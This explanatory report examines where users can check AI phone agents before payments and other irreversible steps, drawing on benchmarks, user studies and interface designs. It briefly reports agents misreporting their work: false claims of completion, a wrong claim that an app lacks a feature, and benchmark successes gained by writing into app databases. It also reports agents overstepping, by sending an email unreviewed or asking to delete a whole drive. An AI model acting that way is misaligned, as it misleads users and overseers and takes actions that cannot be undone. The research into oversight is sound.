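# Checking an AI phone agent's actions before payments and other irreversible steps

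## How phone agents work and which of their steps cannot be undone

A phone agent, or mobile GUI agent, is an AI system that carries out tasks on a smartphone by operating apps through their graphical user interface (GUI), as a person would. The user states a request in ordinary language, and the agent reads the screen, taps, types and swipes until it finishes or gives up. Developers build agents this way because most mobile apps give other software no other means of controlling them, as Ying, Shi and colleagues note in *Coati* (2026), which describes an agent that users install like any other Android app.

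Some errands that people want to delegate to a phone agent involve payments or other steps that cannot be undone. Users may well want to see such a step before it happens, but they save no time by delegating if they watch the agent from start to finish. The best point for a check depends on what the agent does between the request and the payment, and on which of those steps the user can still reverse.

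### The loop

Current phone agents share a loop, which *PriMobiBench* (Cen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) describes in a study of how much private information agents' screenshots reveal. The agent captures the screen, a model interprets the capture and chooses an action, the phone performs it, and a new capture shows the result. The capture is usually a screenshot, but some agents also read the accessibility tree, a structured list of on-screen buttons, labels and fields that Android provides for screen readers and similar aids. The model often runs on a remote server because phones lack the computing power, so the screenshots leave the device.

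A phone agent can take only a few kinds of action. Alibaba's *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) lists clicking at a pair of coordinates, long-pressing, typing, dragging, opening an app, pressing a system button such as "back", and waiting. The agent can also ask the user for missing information or for explicit confirmation before a payment, and it can end the task with a status of success or failure. A tap on a photograph of a curry has the same format as a tap on the button that pays for it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate software, notes that a click carries little meaning of its own but can be high-risk if it confirms a destructive operation.

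Checking the screen after each action matters because, as Ying and colleagues explain, when Android reports that a tap went through, it means only that the system accepted the tap. The button may not have responded, or a pop-up may have appeared on top. In Coati, the model therefore predicts the result of each action, and a lighter model compares the screens before and after and gives one of five verdicts: success, failure, drift into a state that does not fit the task, an unexpected change, or too little evidence to tell. After a failure, the agent plans again. This works well for most taps, since a missed tap wastes only a few seconds, but by the time the agent checks a payment, the money has already been sent.

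Agents also do not always check the screen between actions. Qwen-UI-Agent can issue several actions in one turn and perform them in a row before it captures a new screen. This saves time, but if a batch ended with a tap on the pay button, neither the model nor the user could check the finished cart before the payment.

### One dinner order

Suppose a user asks for two vegetable curries from the usual restaurant, delivered home at seven. The delivery app has several addresses and a card saved. The steps for placing such an order are ordinary.

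| What the agent does | What the user can still do | What may already be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the app and accepts the address it has filled in | Change the address, free | The address is the office, where the last order went |
| Picks the restaurant from a list | Go back, free | It is another branch with the same name |
| Chooses the dish, sets the quantity, adds it to the cart | Remove or change it, free | One portion instead of two |
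| Sets the delivery time | Change it, free | Seven tomorrow, not seven today |
| Opens the checkout with the saved card | Leave the page, free | The card belongs to the user's employer |
| Taps "Place order" | Cancel for a while, perhaps for a fee | Any of the above, now paid for |
| Waits while the kitchen cooks | Complain | Any of the above |

The user can undo every step above the "Place order" row without losing anything. A second grade covers actions that the user can reverse at a price, such as a hotel booking with a cancellation fee or a dinner order in the minutes after payment. A third grade covers actions that the user cannot reverse at all, such as a message that the recipient has read, a file deleted without a backup, or a meal that the kitchen has cooked. Here, "irreversible step" means an action in either of the last two grades, because a user who loses half the price to a cancellation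 fee has also lost money that checking the screen might have saved.

How easily an action can be undone depends on the circumstances, not on the button the agent presses. Cancelling an order may be free one minute after it is placed and useless half an hour later. On one shopping page, a large button adds an item to the cart, and on the next page, a button of the same size and colour immediately buys it with the saved card.

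Most of a run is harmless, and any harm comes from very few taps. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces an example in which an agent was asked to delete one video. The agent opened the file manager, went through its menu to the Movies folder, searched for the file and confirmed the deletion. This took seven screen steps, and only the end of the sequence changed anything. Given the same task, an agent that types system commands instead of tapping needed three steps to list the folder, delete the file and list the folder again. The shorter route also skips the app's confirmation dialog, which is a natural place for a person to step in.

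### Errors that begin before the payment

When an irreversible tap causes harm, the mistake was often made in an earlier step. Ying and colleagues describe a run on a real phone in which the task was to fill in an order form for three copies of an item and submit it. The agent left the counter at two, completed the rest of the form correctly and chose "Submit order". Coati runs a check before it taps a button with a label such as "submit", "send" or "pay", and the check found that the form said two copies instead of three. The agent added the missing copy and then submitted the order. Tapping "Submit order" was the correct final step, but the quantity had been set wrong several steps earlier. Ying and colleagues write that without the check, only the audit at the end of the task could have caught the error, after the order had been submitted.

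The Qwen-UI-Agent report lists quantity errors like the one in that run among six error patterns that recur across apps. In these errors, the agent handles too few or too many objects when the request gives an exact number. Other patterns include picking a near-identical neighbour of the right item and misreading a sort order such as newest to oldest. Each of these errors can put the wrong thing in a cart without any sign of a problem.

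Phone agents also have trouble with pre-filled fields and dates. Alibaba's team reviewed every failed run of an earlier general-purpose model, Qwen 3.7 Plus, on real phones. In 24.7% of them, the model had misread the page, typically by mistaking grey placeholder text for something a person had entered. Another 9.1% involved sliders, scroll wheels and date pickers, where the model swiped a fixed distance each time and kept overshooting the value in both directions. These failures are dangerous when the agent selects the wrong date and continues to the checkout, but an agent that never manages to set a date may not get that far.

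*MobileWeave* (2026) counts the failures of two small models on standard test tasks. Omitted or wrong attributes account for 16 of 122 failed runs for one model and 11 of 97 for the other. Planning failures and failures to find the right element on the screen were each about three times as frequent or more. Wrong details are therefore a minority of failures, but they are probably a larger share of failures in runs that get as far as a payment, because an agent that cannot find the right button cannot complete a purchase.

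Chen and colleagues distinguish where a failure becomes visible from where its cause arose. They apply this distinction to the whole life of a system, from training to maintenance, but it applies equally to a single order. For example, an order may have the wrong address from the first screen, but the mistake becomes visible only when the courier arrives at an empty office.

### Four ways to oversee an agent

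Before the agent opens the app, a person can approve its plan, for example to order two dishes from a particular restaurant, have them delivered home at seven o'clock, and pay with a saved card. The plan is quick to read, but even if it is correct, the app may have the office filled in as the delivery address.

Watching live means following the agent's screen, ready to stop it. The user can in principle catch a wrong address, quantity or date as soon as it appears, but only if they are looking at that moment and the agent is running in the foreground, where its screen is visible. Watching also takes time. On seven everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm or adding a contact, Coati took a median of 64 seconds when its large model decided every step, and 39 seconds when a faster component handled the easy ones.

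When the user approves actions individually, the agent stops at a checkpoint and shows an approval prompt, the message or screen where the user allows or refuses one specific action. The user then reviews only the few taps that matter, provided the system recognises them, but each stop has drawbacks.

Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards relies on the trace, which is the record of its plan, actions, stated reasons and screenshots. This is often enough for a shopping cart or a draft, but with a dinner order, the reviewer may discover a wrong address when the courier is already on the way.

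All four depend on a person paying attention, and three well-known weaknesses make that harder. Overreliance is accepting an agent's work when it is wrong, often because the agent has been right so many times before. Habituation is paying less attention to a prompt after seeing many like it, so that people learn to press "Allow" before reading the text. The third, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement, is that people who monitor a process for rare faults notice fewer of them as time passes, even when they are trying.

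### How reliable phone agents are now

Phone agents are commonly tested on two benchmarks, AndroidWorld and *MobileWorld*. AndroidWorld has 116 tasks in 20 apps, and its scoring program checks the resulting state of the app instead of relying on the agent's claim to have finished. Kong, Zhang and colleagues built *MobileWorld* to be harder. Its 201 tasks take 27.8 steps on average, compared with 14.3 in AndroidWorld, and 62.2% of them involve more than one app, compared with 9.5% in AndroidWorld.

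In October 2026, the top seven entries on the public AndroidWorld leaderboard scored between 97.4% and 100%, well above the human reference of 80%. On the 117 MobileWorld tasks that an agent can do through the screen alone, Qwen-UI-Agent reached 82.1% within 50 steps and 85.5% within 100. *Trace2World* (2026) ranked it first in October, ahead of UI-Venus-2 at 76.1% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 70.1%. Earlier in 2026, the best published result that Gu and colleagues could cite was only 52.1%. On MobileWorld-Real, Alibaba's own test with real phones and live accounts, Qwen-UI-Agent completed 92.2% of the tasks.

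AndroidWorld scores depend considerably on the test rules. Ying and colleagues ran four agents with the same underlying model, on the same task instances and under the official step limit. Coati succeeded on 86.5% of the tasks, Google's Artemis on 77.6%, and FinalRun and Midscene on about 59% each. Artemis, FinalRun and Midscene score around 90% in their developers' own tests, which allowed up to roughly 120 steps, whereas the official limit for a simple task is about ten. Some of the successes in those tests came from writing directly into an app's database. *AndroidFlux* (2026) reports 71.55% for another re-run of FinalRun, compared with a published 97.4%. The lower figures may be too harsh, since a person ordering dinner does not impose a ten-step limit, but an agent installed as an ordinary app cannot write into other apps' databases.

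Even an undisputed success rate would not give the chance of a wrong purchase. Suppose two agents each complete 90 of 100 dinner orders. In the ten failed runs, one agent gets stuck before the checkout, so its user loses no money, while the other pays for the wrong meal. A buyer needs to know the share of runs in which the agent taps the pay button with some detail wrong, but a success rate combines those runs with every other kind of failure.

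The rate of false completion claims is closer to what a buyer needs to know. In Ying and colleagues' tests, 14.5% of the tasks that FinalRun declared finished had failed. For Coati the share was 5.4% (16 of 299), or 8.0% with its checks switched off. Some of these errors did not show on the final screen. One calendar task ended on a date picker that showed the day but hid the time, and the agent twice reported a wrong hour. These percentages are still not rates of wrong purchases, because a false claim may concern a task in which nothing happened, such as a photo that was never taken.

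Benchmarks also give an agent full credit when it makes mistakes but corrects them along the way. Over three rounds of AndroidWorld, Coati's final audit rejected 61 claims of completion, and the agent then went back and solved 40 of those tasks. An agent can go back and correct an edit to a note, but if it repeats a dinner order, it buys a second dinner. A high success rate also doesn't always mean a high recovery rate. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) compared eleven models on 169 tasks and found that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate but the lowest measured rate of recovery after a mistake.

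MobileWorld-Real leaves out tasks that depend on a particular past order, the contents of a cart or a bank card, because testers cannot reliably restore those conditions between runs. This is reasonable for a repeatable test, but it excludes much of what a saved-card purchase involves. Results also carry over poorly from one app to another. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026) reports that a group of models averaged 84.6% on a set of contact-list tasks in Google's Contacts app and 9.0% on the same tasks in another contacts app. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, which made no errors in the first app, completed only half the tasks in the second. Most testing takes place on clean interfaces that do not change during the run, according to *AndroidReality* (2026). A delivery app at dinnertime, by contrast, is full of offers, pop-ups and dishes that have just sold out.

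## Why people want to look before the agent pays

Phone agents now complete most of the tasks in the standard benchmarks, but few people want one to pay without asking first. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) cites a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase on its own.

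Smaller studies help explain the gap, because their participants watched or used an agent and then talked about it. Participants wanted to check the agent's actions because they could not recover a loss, the result would reflect on them, the agent might have chosen something without telling them, and they sometimes learn what they want only when they see the options. The evidence is stronger for some of these reasons than for others, and not all of them are reasons to check at the same moment.

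### Apple's study of computer-use agents

Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026) at Apple give the broadest account of what people want from agents that operate software through its interface, in *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*. They first reviewed nine such agents, two of which had phone versions, and showed a draft list of design considerations to eight designers, engineers and researchers. The final list has 21 entries, including how a user should control the agent when an action has serious consequences.

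They then held sessions with 20 of the company's employees using the Wizard of Oz method, in which a person secretly plays the part of the machine. The team told participants it had built a simple browser agent, but a researcher in another room moved the mouse and typed. Participants gave written commands and could press a button to interrupt.

Ten participants looked for holiday homes on Airbnb, and ten shopped on Apple's website. Some runs included deliberate errors, such as the "agent" getting stuck in a loop while looking for a yellow iPad mini, or picking the wrong dates for a stay without any sign of trouble. Each group also had one risky task. The Airbnb group told the agent to pay for the reservation, and the shopping group saw it open a chat with customer service, so only half of the participants dealt with a payment.

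Participants consistently wanted the agent to ask permission before an irreversible step. P2, a designer, wanted it to ask before making any purchase that could not be cancelled. P6, an engineer, wanted the agent's plan to mark any step that would make a payment, log in, create an account or change personal information, and wanted to approve those steps. P19 found it "a bit scary" that the agent might start a voice call with a company representative, and expected it to ask first. Cheng and colleagues coded 612 quotations but do not count how many participants held each view, and P6 is the only one they quote on account changes.

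The same participants liked being able to see the agent's actions on the screen, but they generally agreed that they would not follow a whole run in detail because, as P3 pointed out, using the agent would then save little time or energy. P5 wanted to hear nothing until the agent had logged in, added a payment method and reached the final click, in effect asking for a single checkpoint before mistakes become harder to correct.

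### Losses that people cannot recover

Purchases themselves did not always bother the participants. P2 objected to purchases with no way to cancel. P11 was concerned about the amount, and thought people would let an agent pay for a pizza once it had worked the first few times but might hesitate over a large purchase. P11 was in the shopping group, so was imagining a payment rather than reacting to one.

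Shimizu and colleagues tested such conditions more systematically. Fifteen people played a shopper described in a profile and judged clothing purchases and hotel bookings, 270 cases in all. For each case they chose the most they would let an agent do: not buy, confirm first, or buy automatically. The researchers started from a case in which everything favoured buying and, in most of the variants, changed one detail, such as making the sale final or removing information about fit. "Confirm first" was the most common answer. The raters' limits shifted sharply with the return policy, price, product information and time pressure, even though the product stayed the same. The raters also disagreed about the same cases, so a single rule would not suit everyone. Two of the fifteen had co-written the paper, and nobody spent real money.

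Software developers make a similar distinction when they grant permissions to coding agents. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners who use agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which often ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. The researchers then used the findings to design a survey, which 115 people took and in which 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of those 107, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, and 69.2% were less willing to let an agent delete files. In addition, 76.6% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain wider system privileges.

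One interviewee, P12, had seen an agent ask to delete the entire C drive. P12 keeps backups so that mistakes are recoverable, and prefers to carry out any justified deletion personally. Salerno and colleagues conclude that developers consider both the type of action and whether they can undo it. A backup can't reverse a payment, so someone who has paid for the wrong dinner can only ask for a refund.

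### Answering for what the agent does

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) surveyed 64 Virginia Tech students, most of them in computer science, about how much control they like to keep when they delegate to an automated system. Of these students, 42% preferred shared control and 33% wanted to do most things by hand with occasional help. Only 6% preferred to delegate fully, and 5% wanted full manual control.

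Twenty of the students, all computer science undergraduates, then took part in individual sessions of about 45 minutes with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. All of them had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or a comparable agent. They did five tasks in the same order:

1. find a tuition deadline in a folder of documents
2. write and send an email to a professor
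3. compare three internship offers
4. plan a two-day schedule
5. check which version of an assignment to submit and whether anything was missing

After each task, participants rated the agent from 1 to 5 on seven scales, including how much they trusted it and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

Students trusted the agent least with the email, and it was the task where they most wanted the agent to ask first. Trust averaged 3.10 for the email and between 3.80 and 3.95 for the other tasks. Ratings for wanting the agent to ask first averaged 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other tasks. The version of OpenClaw in the study sent the email without showing it to the student. All 20 students mentioned this in their written comments, and 18 wrote that they had wanted a preview. P18 had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should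 have waited for a person to review the text, because P18 might have wanted to add or leave out some context.

Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret. The user understands what the agent did and accepts that it did the work competently, but regrets that it acted without permission. It also followed smaller actions. After the scheduling task, eight students were surprised that OpenClaw had saved a file to their folder without telling them. Delegation regret would explain why a user might object even to a correct purchase, such as the right curry ordered before the user had a chance to see the delivery fee.

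Some of the students' regret may have been about the quality of the email as well as the missing preview. Students rated its success at 3.70 on average, while every other task scored at least 4.30. Pochampally and colleagues argue that students withdrew trust because the email was irreversible and visible to someone else, and that high stakes alone would not have had this effect. They cite the assignment check, which had the highest stakes but the lowest demand for approval. In that task, however, the agent only named the file, and the student could still verify the advice before submitting anything. The comparison shows that people treat advice differently from action. The researchers acknowledge that it cannot separate the effect of irreversibility from the effect of having a recipient.

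Of the reasons people have for looking, responsibility has the least direct support. An email to a professor reflects on the student whose name is on it. Many payments are not seen by anyone the user knows, but some are, such as a charge to an employer's card or a gift sent to the wrong person. Participants in the Apple study made a similar point about contact with other people, and wanted the agent always to hand control back in those cases. In the practitioner survey, 30.8% said they were more careful with agents at work than on personal projects. Fear of blame could explain this, but it could equally be that the files at work were more valuable. None of these studies asked people directly whether they want to look because they expect to take the blame. Legal liability for an agent's purchase is a separate question.

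### Choices the user never sees

One task in the Apple study was deliberately ambiguous. Participants asked the agent to find out about Apple TV, a name that several products share. P13 did not want the agent to pick one, because a user who lands on the wrong page may never discover that the other product exists. P18 wanted it to stop and list the options. P17 was happy for it to guess, as long as the alternatives did not lead to very different results.

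People can easily overlook details even when they are supposed to be watching the agent. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people watched recordings of OpenAI's agent Operator carrying out tasks on mock websites, each with one manipulative design. Viewers could pause a recording, or skip the task if they disagreed with what the agent was doing. Several looked only at the item Operator had selected. One participant, P7, said, "I did not even see other ones." Another, P1, accepted the agent's choice of trash bags, then went back to the website, noticed that they might be a smaller size, and decided against them.

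These accounts give people a reason to check before payment, but they also show the limits of checking only then. A checkout page shows the dish, the restaurant and the price, but not the nearer branch that the agent passed over, so a user who never saw the list has no way to notice the omission. Stopping before payment helps most with details the user can recognise as wrong, such as the office address or a single portion, and much less with choices that look reasonable until the user sees the alternatives.

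Alternatives matter even more when the user has not yet decided what to buy. Cheng and colleagues found that people expect different things from an agent depending on how definite their goal is. P15 described a repetitive job with exact instructions, and wanted the agent to carry it out and report back at the end. P19 imagined planning a trip to an unfamiliar country, and wanted the agent to offer suggestions and let the plan grow. A user in P19's position doesn't yet have a clear preference to check the final booking against, so seeing the options early helps more than confirming the booking late. Apart from P1's trash bags, this evidence comes mainly from situations that people imagined.

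### Trust and willingness to delegate

If people checked an agent only because they doubted its ability, the wish to check should fade as agents improve. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) examined how trust relates to delegation among 56 people at the Politecnico di Milano, most of whom studied computer science and engineering.

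Each participant watched seven short videos of everyday activities and answered a question about the order of events. The website then showed them an answer labelled as coming from an AI system. For some groups this was actually the correct solution from the dataset, and for some others the researchers had planted errors. The participants rated their trust from 0 to 4. They then said whether they would reject the AI's help, use it but check the output independently, or delegate fully when summarising a similar video in future. Over the 392 trials, they chose checking 58.7% of the time, rejection 29.1% and full delegation 12.2%.

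These were statements of intent, with no consequences for the person who made them. For later studies, Chiatti and colleagues propose the "delegation traces" of the title, which would log what people actually hand over to an AI system, what they inspect and when they take back control.

Trust strongly affected participants' choices. When a participant's trust was one point above their own average, the odds of their choosing a stronger form of delegation were about 15 times as high (95% confidence interval 7 to 31). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so this does not mean that delegation became 15 times as likely. Yet participants kept control in 79.3% of the trials with a trust rating of 3 or 4. That figure combines two quite different levels of trust and counts rejecting the AI altogether as keeping control.

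| Trust rating | Trials | Reject the AI's help | Use it and check | Delegate fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 175 | 88 | 84 | 3 |
| 3 | 153 | 26 | 109 | 18 |
| 4 | 64 | 0 | 37 | 27 |

Participants delegated fully in 2% of trials at the lower trust ratings, 12% at a rating of 3 and 42% at 4, the top rating. More trust removed a good part of the wish to check, but participants at the top rating still chose to check in 58% of trials, on a task where a mistake would have had no consequences for them.

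The student study suggests that people may still want to check an agent's actions because they want to keep the final decision. Checking for errors becomes less worthwhile as the agent makes fewer of them, but wanting the final decision does not depend on how often the agent is wrong. P18 wanted to review the email because P18 might have changed it, which could be true even of a good email. Chiatti and colleagues likewise suggest that people may keep oversight despite high trust when they feel accountable for the result, though they did not test this.

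People may also supervise an AI less the longer they use it. In the Milan study, the odds of choosing stronger delegation rose by about 22% with each successive task, after controlling for trust, which showed no such trend. The participants may have been growing comfortable with the AI or getting tired, and the confidence interval (2% to 45%) barely excludes no effect. Working developers report something similar over much longer periods. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31.8% said they watch an agent less closely after several reliable runs, and 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time.

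Salerno and colleagues warn that people who keep clicking "allow" may be tired or short of time rather than more trusting, and may not want the system to make the same decision for them in future. One of their interviewees, P08, trusted the tool but did not take this to mean that it does what it claims. Others ran the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits the damage it can do, and trusted the sandbox more than the agent. A phone agent with a saved card has no such protection unless something limits what it can spend.

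### Phone users spending their own money

Nearly all the detailed evidence comes from people who work with software or are training to. The Apple participants were employees of one technology company, and Cheng and colleagues note that this may have inclined them to give answers that would look good to their colleagues. The students in Virginia and most of those in Milan were computer scientists. Research on whether people catch an agent's errors often has the same limitation. For example, the twelve participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) were also employees of a large technology firm.

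Two small surveys sampled people closer to ordinary phone users, but they asked different questions. *UIAnchor* (2026), which presents a phone agent, surveyed 71 regular smartphone users aged 19 to 38 and found strong demand for automation, with privacy as a main barrier. It concluded that trust depends on whether the agent can notice and repair its own mistakes, but that ability is of little use after a payment the user cannot reverse. *See-Control* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2025) collected 25 questionnaires from people of varied ages and educational backgrounds. Seventeen were reluctant to use existing phone agents, and 18 were worried about privacy and security. But the paper proposes a robotic arm that taps the phone from outside, and 20 of the 25 thought a household robot should be able to operate a phone. Their reluctance evidently depended on how the agent worked, and the reported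 results do not cover checking before a payment.

Technical participants may want confirmation more or less than other users do. Pochampally and colleagues argue that their students were unusually comfortable with AI, so less technical people should want confirmation at least as strongly. This is plausible, but people who know how software fails may also worry about errors that other users wouldn't think to look for, such as an agent choosing the wrong branch of a restaurant. The survey of 25,590 people is the best sign that reluctance to let an agent pay extends well beyond software specialists, though its respondents were also describing what they would do.

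Stated preferences are probably a better guide to what people want than to what they will do. In the Milan study, choosing "use with verification" took one click, but verifying something takes time. The developers surveyed by Salerno and colleagues were the only participants in these studies who described regular experience with permission prompts. Of these developers, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. These figures are self-reported, so their actual attention may well be lower.

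People might be more attentive with their own money at stake than they were in any of these studies. They might also feel that checking takes too much effort for the sum involved, as P11 suggested with the pizza. They will probably want to keep checking expensive or non-refundable purchases the longest, and lose interest soonest in checking small, familiar orders that have gone well several times. A regular dinner order is in the second group, even though the user cannot undo it once the kitchen has started cooking.

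## Watching the agent live, leaving it in the background, or seeing the screen only when needed

An ordinary phone shows one app at a time, and a phone agent needs an app to be open before it can tap anything. If the agent runs in the foreground, the app fills the screen. During a food order, for example, the user can see the restaurant list, the cart and the address, but cannot answer a message until the agent finishes, and a stray touch may interfere with its work. If the app runs in the background, the user can use the phone but no longer sees what the agent is doing.

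Users can also miss mistakes when they watch the agent in the foreground. *Navigation Alone Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on agents that assist people on the web, notes that actions often change a page before the user can inspect the result. On a phone, the delivery app's page with the office address filled in may be visible for only a second or two.

When the agent runs in the background, the user depends on what the system shows them. This may be a notification, a written summary, a picture of the app or the app itself, and some of these expose mistakes much better than others.

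### How a virtual display works

Phone operating systems normally tie a running app to the physical display, which is why an agent that taps through an app takes over the phone. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AOHP*, describe a modified version of Android that breaks this tie with virtual displays, screens that exist only in software. On Android, the technique generally works as follows:

1. The operating system creates a display that has a width, a height and a pixel density but no glass. Whatever an app draws there goes into a block of memory.
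2. The system opens the delivery app on that display, and the app lays out its pages as it would on a real phone.
3. The agent reads the picture from memory and sends its taps to the virtual display. The user's own taps go to whatever is on the physical screen.
4. When the user needs to look, the system copies the picture, or a rectangle cut out of it, into a window on the physical screen. It can also pass the user's touches back to the app, or move the whole app to the physical screen.

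AOHP uses virtual displays for tasks that involve a lot of waiting or can run side by side. For example, an agent could look up the delivery fee in three apps while the user reads something else.

The agent's virtual display may go blank on payment pages, where the user most wants to look. Android lets an app mark a window as secure, which keeps it out of screenshots and off any display that the system does not treat as secure. Banking apps often use this setting. To show these windows, the software that creates the virtual display needs the privileges to make that display secure.

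Zhao and colleagues compared AOHP with standard Android on 30 tasks in real apps, using the same agent, OpenClaw, on both. With AOHP, the completion rate, which gives partial credit for half-finished tasks, rose from 54.44% to 75.56%, and the agent worked 44.21% faster. But AOHP also gave the agent simplified descriptions of each screen, direct system commands and several other aids, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the virtual displays. The study measured the agent's performance and its compliance with security rules, but not what a user would have noticed.

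### Bringing a view forward

AgentLens, a phone agent that Kim, Joung and colleagues presented at the UIST conference on user interfaces in 2026, runs in the background and shows a view when it needs the user. They built it after early studies to inform the design. The view can be the app's full screen, part of that screen, or a newly generated interface, depending on the interaction. *Calm Agent* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites AgentLens as an important example of communication that comes just in time and intrudes as little as possible.

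For the dinner order, the three views might look like this just before payment:

| View | What the user might see | Where the content comes from | What the user could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full app screen | The checkout page, including its offers | The app | Details further down the page or in small print |
| Part of the screen | The cart with two curries and the total | The app, cropped | An address outside the crop |
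| Generated interface | A card with the dish, time and price | The system's reading of the app | Anything that the system misread or left out |

A full screen takes longest to read and covers whatever the user was doing. A crop is quicker to read and works well when the question is about one item, such as which of two dishes to order. A generated interface can arrange the choices for a small window and leave out the advertising.

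In AgentLens, however, the agent chooses the view. If it has accepted the office address without noticing, it has no particular reason to show the address line. The agent is therefore most likely to choose the wrong view when it is confidently mistaken, which is also when the user most needs to see the page.

Kim and colleagues tested AgentLens with 21 people, and 18 of them preferred it. It scored 1.94 on the PSSUQ, a standard usability questionnaire with a scale from 1 to 7, where lower is better. Participants rated their intention to adopt it at 6.43 out of 7. These ratings are strong, but they measure how much people liked the interface, not how many errors they would catch with it. People may like a view because it is short, even if that leaves less room for details they need to check, such as the address.

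### What a generated view loses as evidence

Users can check the order against their request on the app's own page or on a generated card. The card shows only the agent's account of the order, so if the agent has misread the page, the card will repeat the mistake.

For example, Alibaba's earlier model often mistook grey placeholder text for a real entry. Suppose the delivery page has an empty time field with "7:00 pm" in grey as a hint. An attentive user may notice the grey text on the app's own page. But a generated card would show "7:00 pm" in the same type as everything else, so the user couldn't tell from the card that the agent had never set a time.

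An agent can also be wrong about what the app offers. *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to set custom margins in Microsoft Word. It failed to find the settings and reported that there was no such option, although Word has one. An interface generated from the same reading of the program would have left the option out, and a user who saw only that interface would have had no reason to doubt it.

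A cropped screenshot is safer in this respect because its pixels come directly from the app, so the agent can leave out details but can't misstate them.

The app's own screen is not a complete record either. In Coati's calendar task, the last screen showed the day but hid the time. A checkout page may put the address at the top and the total at the bottom, so no single screenshot shows both. Some comparisons also need a generated view, because no app shows its competitors' fees. AOHP goes furthest in this direction by generating what Zhao and colleagues call service entrances, such as one shopping screen that gathers products from several shops and lets the user compare and buy them.

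Each entrance has a presentation policy, which decides which intermediate results the user sees. Zhao and colleagues intend this to personalise the screen without hiding consequential decisions, and AOHP requires explicit confirmation before it submits a purchase. The policy can protect the user only if it identifies which decisions are consequential, including some that look minor. For example, choosing the wrong restaurant branch can send the food to the wrong side of town.

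Designers can recover some of the lost evidence by limiting what the model writes. Ordinary code could copy the address and the total from the app's fields into the card, and the card could include a button that opens the real page. AOHP already has a component that might do the copying. It replaces sensitive details, such as a home address or card number, with labelled placeholders before the agent sees them, and a trusted part of the operating system fills in the real values when an app needs them. Zhao and colleagues designed this to keep secrets from the agent, but in principle the same component could also write the true address into an approval card without the agent handling it.

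### Brief visits to a running task

AgentLens shows the user a view when the agent needs them. Jin and colleagues ask how users should be able to look in whenever they choose. They note that a task may run for minutes or hours while its user has only a few seconds to spare for it. A user returning to a typical chat-based agent has to open its window, reread the conversation to work out the task's status, and type a request for any change.

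Calm Agent, their proposal, divides what a returning user might want into three activities. To delegate is to state or revise a goal in words. To adjust is to use a control that is already there, such as a pause button. To check is to read the current state without giving any instruction. All three draw on one stored record of the task, which Jin and colleagues write as T = ⟨G, C, S, A, H⟩:

- **G**, the goal: two vegetable curries for dinner
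- **C**, the constraints: the usual restaurant, delivery at seven
- **S**, the state that the system can observe: the cart, the address, the total
- **A**, the actions now available: change the time, cancel
- **H**, the history of what the agent has done

Delegating can change G and C, adjusting triggers one of the actions in A, and checking reads S. S should contain what the system has observed in the app, while G contains what the user asked for. If a status card filled in "delivery at seven" from G, it would look correct even if the app showed a different time. Jin and colleagues therefore want feedback to reflect observed execution, and the interface to make it obvious when the agent cannot establish the current state.

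The prototype, Orvlet, runs on a desktop computer and works in a hidden browser. It shows each task as a small pill-shaped label at the edge of the screen, and the label fades after three seconds without activity. Pointing at the label opens a card with more detail and a few controls. If the agent needs information, its question stays at the edge of the screen until the user reads or dismisses it.

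No user study has tested Orvlet, so it is unclear whether people would understand a task correctly after a three-second visit. The examples also carry little risk: background music, two clocks and a countdown, the number of stars on a software project, and a pair of share prices. Checking the music late does no harm, but a user who checks a dinner order late may already have paid for it. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a compact display limited to frequent controls may hide rare but necessary decisions, and paying is one such decision.

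*Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the returning user more information, with both a summary of the completed actions and a replay. While the agent works in the background, a small window shows its general state. When the agent works in the foreground, Sidekick speaks and displays its reasoning. Unlike a summary, a replay lets the user go back to the address page that was visible for a second and read it properly. But going through a replay takes time, and it can only prevent a wrong payment if the agent has stopped before paying.

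### Agents that use commands instead of the screen

All of these designs depend on having a screen to show, but some phone agents never look at one. The coding agents that Gu and colleagues tested receive only text from a command line, without screenshots or an accessibility tree, and reply with commands. The best of them, Claude Code with the model Opus 4.7, completed 71.8% of the AndroidWorld tasks and 51.9% of the MobileWorld tasks.

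Commands are especially useful for jobs that apps handle badly. Gu and colleagues wrote 45 templates for such tasks, such as deleting every installer file in the Downloads folder or finding out which apps have permission to use the phone's location. The command-line agents completed 60.7% to 68.9% of these tasks, compared with 22.2% to 33.3% for the screen-based agents.

Commands are attractive because they are fast, but that speed also removes the user's chance to see what will be affected. Someone who deletes forty files by hand sees their names while selecting them. A single command can delete all forty at once, so a user who wants to check has to see the list before the command runs. Gu and colleagues instruct their agents to find the relevant data, inspect it, act and then verify the result, but the user does not necessarily see the output that the agent reads at each step.

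A command includes the name of the file it will delete, whereas a tap is only a pair of coordinates. For a programmer who can read it, the command may therefore be better evidence than a screenshot. But most phone users would need the agent to explain the command in plain language, so they would again be relying on the agent's account.

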